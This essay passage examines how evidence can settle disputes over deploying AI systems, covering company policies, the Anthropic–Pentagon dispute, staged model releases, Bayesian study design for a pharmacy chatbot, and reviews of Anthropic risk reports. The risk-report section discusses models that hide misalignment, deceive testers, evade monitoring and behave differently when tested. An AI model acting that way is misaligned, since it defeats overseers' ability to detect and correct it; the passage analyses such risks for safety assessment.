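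The three companies' different age limits reflect how little evidence there is about minors. Few trials have tested companion or therapy chatbots on teenagers, and no result supports a minimum age of 13 over 18. Company policies on weapons also change with politics. Google's AI principles ruled out building AI for weapons until February 2025, when the company dropped that promise, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

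### The dispute with the Pentagon

Military customers can negotiate their own terms, and in early 2026 one negotiation failed publicly. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said it also protected against those two uses.

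Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each refusal. He said current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, an empirical claim that good enough test results could in principle reverse. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that it is incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would only strengthen that objection.

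The Pentagon's main argument was that the law already limits what the military can do, and that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful operations. Someone could share Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons and still accept this, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. The reply is that no company has to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the law may not yet address what AI makes possible. For example, the government can legally buy many kinds of personal data, and AI makes it much easier to combine them into a profile of each citizen. Neither side's argument depends much on how often the models make mistakes.

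### Restricting a model, or its behaviour

A company can also restrict who gets a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its unusual hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. This resembles the threshold rule that Raman and colleagues defend, except that Anthropic still gave some users access.

Evidence influenced this decision more than most. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public data and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable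 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use the model to restricting what they could ask it to do. It still had to decide how much risk to accept, which the tests couldn't determine.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, instead restricts how a model behaves in any use. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and let a task fail if completing it requires getting around a rule. An agent that can't book a patient's appointment without using someone else's password would have to stop, even if the patient needed the appointment. This priority is a choice of values, and it will sometimes leave users worse off. Whether models would obey is an empirical question, but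 Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

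## How evidence can settle a deployment dispute, and when it cannot

Utah told Doctronic in advance what its AI must achieve before it can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Two researchers who disagree about a deployment can also set terms in advance. They state the exact use, find the question that divides them, choose a study that can answer it, agree on what each possible result would mean, and decide when to stop or expand the deployment.

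### From a vague dispute to a testable question

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to offer a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their prescriptions. A sceptic thinks it is too dangerous and a supporter thinks it is safe. To make sure they have the same product and users in mind, they first write down which model and instructions the chatbot uses, which customers and medicines it covers, whether a pharmacist checks the replies, and what customers would do without it. They also define the harm as a death or hospital admission within two weeks that independent doctors blame on one of the chatbot's replies.

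Next they look for a crux, which is a question whose answer would change at least one side's conclusion. To test a question, each side says what it would conclude if the answer were yes and if it were no. For example, if they ask whether the chatbot can pass a pharmacy exam, the supporter would launch it either way, and the sceptic would refuse either way because exam scores are weak evidence of how it will perform with real users, so the question is not a crux. If learning how often the chatbot seriously harms someone would change both their minds, the harm rate is a crux.

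*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk, sorts the premises behind people's views into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the pharmacy example, a definitional premise might be that a fainting spell counts as serious harm, and a factual one that many customers take blood thinners. A causal premise might be that people skip doses after reading about side effects, and a moral one that patients are owed a conversation with a person. A study of harm rates might not settle the moral premise.

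### What each result would mean

The sceptic expects serious harm in 1 of 1,000 uses and the supporter expects it in 1 of 20,000. They agree to study 5,000 uses. At the sceptic's rate, the chance of seeing no serious harm is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or 0.7%. At the supporter's rate, it is 78%. Seeing no serious harm is therefore about 116 times as likely if the supporter is right.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this ratio into new odds:

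new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under one view ÷ chance of it under the other)

If the sceptic started at 10 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, a clean result changes the odds to about 12 to 1 (116 to 10) in favour of the lower rate. The supporter in the table starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

| Serious harms in 5,000 uses | Chance if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 20,000 | Sceptic's new odds | Supporter's new odds |
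|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 78% | 12 to 1 for the lower rate | 1,160 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 | 3.4% | 19% | 1.7 to 1 for the higher rate | 58 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 2 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 35 to 1 for the higher rate | 2.9 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 3 | 14% | 0.2% | 690 to 1 for the higher rate | 6.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

Both would favour the lower rate after no harms and the higher rate after three or more, but they would still disagree after one or two. They could therefore agree to expand the service after no harms, stop it after three or more, and study another 5,000 uses after one or two. The chance of that inconclusive result is 12% if the sceptic is right and 22% if the supporter is.

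They should write this rule down before they see any data. Otherwise the supporter could dismiss three harms as isolated cases, and the sceptic could decide that a clean result showed only that the customers were healthy. They should also commit to publishing whatever they find. If 100 companies each ran this study on a chatbot with the sceptic's harm rate, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one got a clean result, and that company would be the most eager to publish.

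The calculation assumes that the study finds every serious harm. If it found only half of them, a clean result would be about 11 times as likely under the supporter's view as under the sceptic's, instead of 116 times, and the sceptic would end up almost undecided. Phoning every customer two weeks later would therefore be much better than waiting for complaints. The calculation also compares only the two researchers' rates, but a rate of 1 in 5,000, which neither proposed, would produce a clean result 37% of the time.

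The point in dispute determines what kind of study researchers need. A benchmark can compare the chatbot's answers with a reference book but can't count injured customers. Researchers who follow up with customers can count harms that doctors can trace to a reply, such as an overdose. Many falls among elderly people would have happened without the chatbot, so researchers would need a randomised control group to tell whether it caused additional ones.

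### How many clean uses are enough

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of the highest harm rate that is still plausible after a study finds no harms. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no harms in *n* uses is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

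After 5,000 uses without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 1 in 1,667. That rules out the sceptic's rate, but ruling out every rate above the supporter's 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 uses without harm. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or about 47,000 if one of them causes harm.

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, reviewers blamed the tool for no serious event among the 4,693 patients analysed in its group. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such events is about 3 in 4,693, or 1 in 1,560. At that rate, the tool would cause about 640 serious harms per million patients. The trial was too small to distinguish a tool that almost never causes serious harm from one that does so for 1 patient in 2,000.

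This limit also assumes that reviewers recognised the harms the tool caused. Comparing all deaths and hospital admissions in the two groups avoids that assumption but is much less precise. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool could have cut the odds of death or admission by as much as 70% or raised them by as much as 94%. A 94% increase would mean about three extra events per 1,000 patients, roughly five times the limit from the rule of three.

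Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They decided not to extend it to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions, which would have taken far more patients. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. An early review like this can catch a disaster, but even if 1,000 uses cause no harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 333.

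### When opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together. The best-known one on AI, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly people with a strong record in forecasting, put it at 0.12%.

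Participants looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. The institute's *adversarial-collab* data include each person's forecasts under each possible answer. The pharmacy researchers tested for cruxes in the same way.

Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, treats the project as a study of the method's limits. The participants had spent weeks on each other's arguments, so lack of information was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

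The sceptics and the concerned group agreed more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. The apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was therefore partly about when the harm might occur.

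Most deployment disputes should be easier to settle, because the outcome can be observed within weeks, such as whether a pharmacy's customers come to harm. Newer collaborations in other subjects have also chosen questions that an experiment can answer. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested three rival hypotheses about whether people's politics affect how readily they change their beliefs. They preregistered two studies with 6,181 people in total, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The effects they found were very small and gave little support to broad claims about either side of politics.

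In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help opponents in another psychology dispute, about how strongly members of a minority stand out to observers. There seems to be no published adversarial collaboration on deploying an LLM system. The dispute about ChatGPT Health would have been a good candidate. The two teams could have agreed beforehand on the answer format and on whether "get seen today" counts as undertriage.

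### Releasing a system in stages

A staged release limits how many people use a system before there is good evidence about it. The developer starts with a few users and adds more only if the results meet a standard set in advance.

After *n* uses without a serious harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A next stage with ten times as many uses could then cause up to 30 serious harms on average, and one with twice as many could cause up to six, unless someone stops it early. But smaller steps delay the benefits, because growing from 1,000 uses to about a million takes ten doublings and only three tenfold steps. The developer also has to wait between stages for as long as a harm takes to appear, which may be days for an overdose and months for dependence on a companion chatbot.

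Anthropic staged the release of its Claude Mythos models for a different reason, to give defenders a head start. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says the company already had models of this class in February 2026, four months before the general release. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting, but that the delay gave many companies time to secure their systems.

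Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* gives only one precedent for keeping a new model from the public entirely, which is OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI held GPT-2 back out of general caution, and it turned out to be harmless. Anthropic already had evidence of a specific danger when it kept Mythos from the public.

The first stage of the Mythos release could reveal little about how criminals would use the model, because they didn't have access to it. Similarly, a pharmacy that began its deployment with young, healthy customers would learn least about the people most likely to be harmed.

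### Safety cases and the METR review

If a single harm would be a catastrophe, it makes no sense to wait and count harms. A developer can instead present a safety case, the written argument Raman and colleagues want from companies. Anthropic published an early version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They called the risk of actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the report as the first thing like a safety case that a developer had made for a model.

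Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed, and another is that if they did, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Together, these two claims support a stronger conclusion than either does alone. With invented numbers, if there were a 5% chance of hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail, the chance of catastrophe would be 2%.

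Multiplying the numbers works only if 40% is still the right failure rate for a model that has already deceived its testers. A model that was unusually good at acting covertly could pass the alignment tests and also evade the monitoring, so the risk would be higher than 2%. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than researchers think and behave differently in them, as Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

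Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

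Researchers can agree that a risk is low while rejecting the argument for that conclusion, and the disagreement matters because the reason the risk is low affects how long it will stay low. If the models are safe because they can't yet do much damage, the risk will rise as they improve, whereas good safeguards might continue to work for the next model. A company that relied on the conclusion alone could release a more capable model without noticing that it had lost its main protection.

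METR found similar problems with Anthropic's arguments about automated research and development, in which AI does much of the work of improving AI or other technology. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR thought the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

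Outside reviewers depend on what a company lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers can't check how it got from the evidence to its conclusions.

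These reviews concern catastrophes, but a pharmacy could organise a safety case for its chatbot in the same way. The pharmacy might claim that the chatbot rarely gives a wrong dose, that the chatbot passes unclear questions to a pharmacist, and that the pharmacist replies within ten minutes. The sceptic could then test each claim and would know which failures would undermine the case.

### Evidence ages and may not transfer

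METR published its October review 14 weeks after 15 July, the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the cut-off was already some time in the past when the report came out. Anthropic's policy calls for a new report every three to six months, which gives each safety case a rough expiry date. However, the company can change the policy whenever it likes, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

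Trial results go out of date faster because trials take longer. The results of the Kenyan trial appeared on 26 June 2026, according to epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), more than 11 months after the last patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues call the results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions of the model to reason better. They may be right, but a better model could also make clinicians less careful, and its remaining errors would then do more harm.

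Frequent updates also make rare harms harder to rule out. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot is used 5,000 times every three months, and its model is replaced at the end of each three-month period. Collecting 30,000 uses without harm would take 18 months and cover six models. Combining the results makes sense only if the models are similar enough in the ways that matter for safety.

Results from an old model can still be partial evidence about a new one. The researchers could give both models the same questions and examine any answers that changed. They could also keep the old model for a random half of customers during the first weeks and compare the two groups. If the models behaved similarly, they might decide to treat 30,000 clean uses of the old one as equivalent to 10,000 of the new one. The upper limit on the failure rate would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,300. That discount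 is a guess, so they should agree on it in advance, along with which changes would reset the count to zero.

Results may not carry over to different users either. The Kenyan trial ran in one private network of urban clinics that already audited its clinicians' work, and it excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might benefit more. Clinicians there might also be worse at noticing bad suggestions, and only a study in those clinics could show which effect is larger.

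The rule of three applies separately to each group of users. If people over 80 account for only 50 of the pharmacy's 5,000 uses, their harm rate could plausibly be as high as 6% even if no harm was observed.

### Agreeing on the numbers and still disagreeing

After a study of 5,000 uses that found no serious harms, the sceptic would still see about an 8% chance that the higher rate is correct. Over a million uses, that means an 8% chance of 1,000 serious harms and a 92% chance of 50, for an average of about 125. Most of that average comes from the less likely, higher rate. The supporter could accept all these figures and still want to launch, while the sceptic wanted to test 30,000 more uses first. They would then disagree about how much risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for an earlier benefit, which the study can't settle.

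People who disagree about deploying a pharmacy chatbot can check whether they disagree about values by asking what each of them would conclude if the chatbot never harmed anyone. Someone who would still object may think that a pharmacist owes patients a conversation. The psychiatrists who disagreed about how often a chatbot should mention that it is an AI may also have disagreed about values. A trial could measure how many distressed users close the chat after such a reminder, but it could not determine whether they have a right to hear it.

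Some objections that sound moral also contain a prediction. A person who says patients deserve a human pharmacist may expect a pharmacy chain to dismiss its pharmacists once its chatbot works. The chain could promise to keep them for two years, and anyone could check whether it did. If the person still objects after that, someone has to decide without further data.
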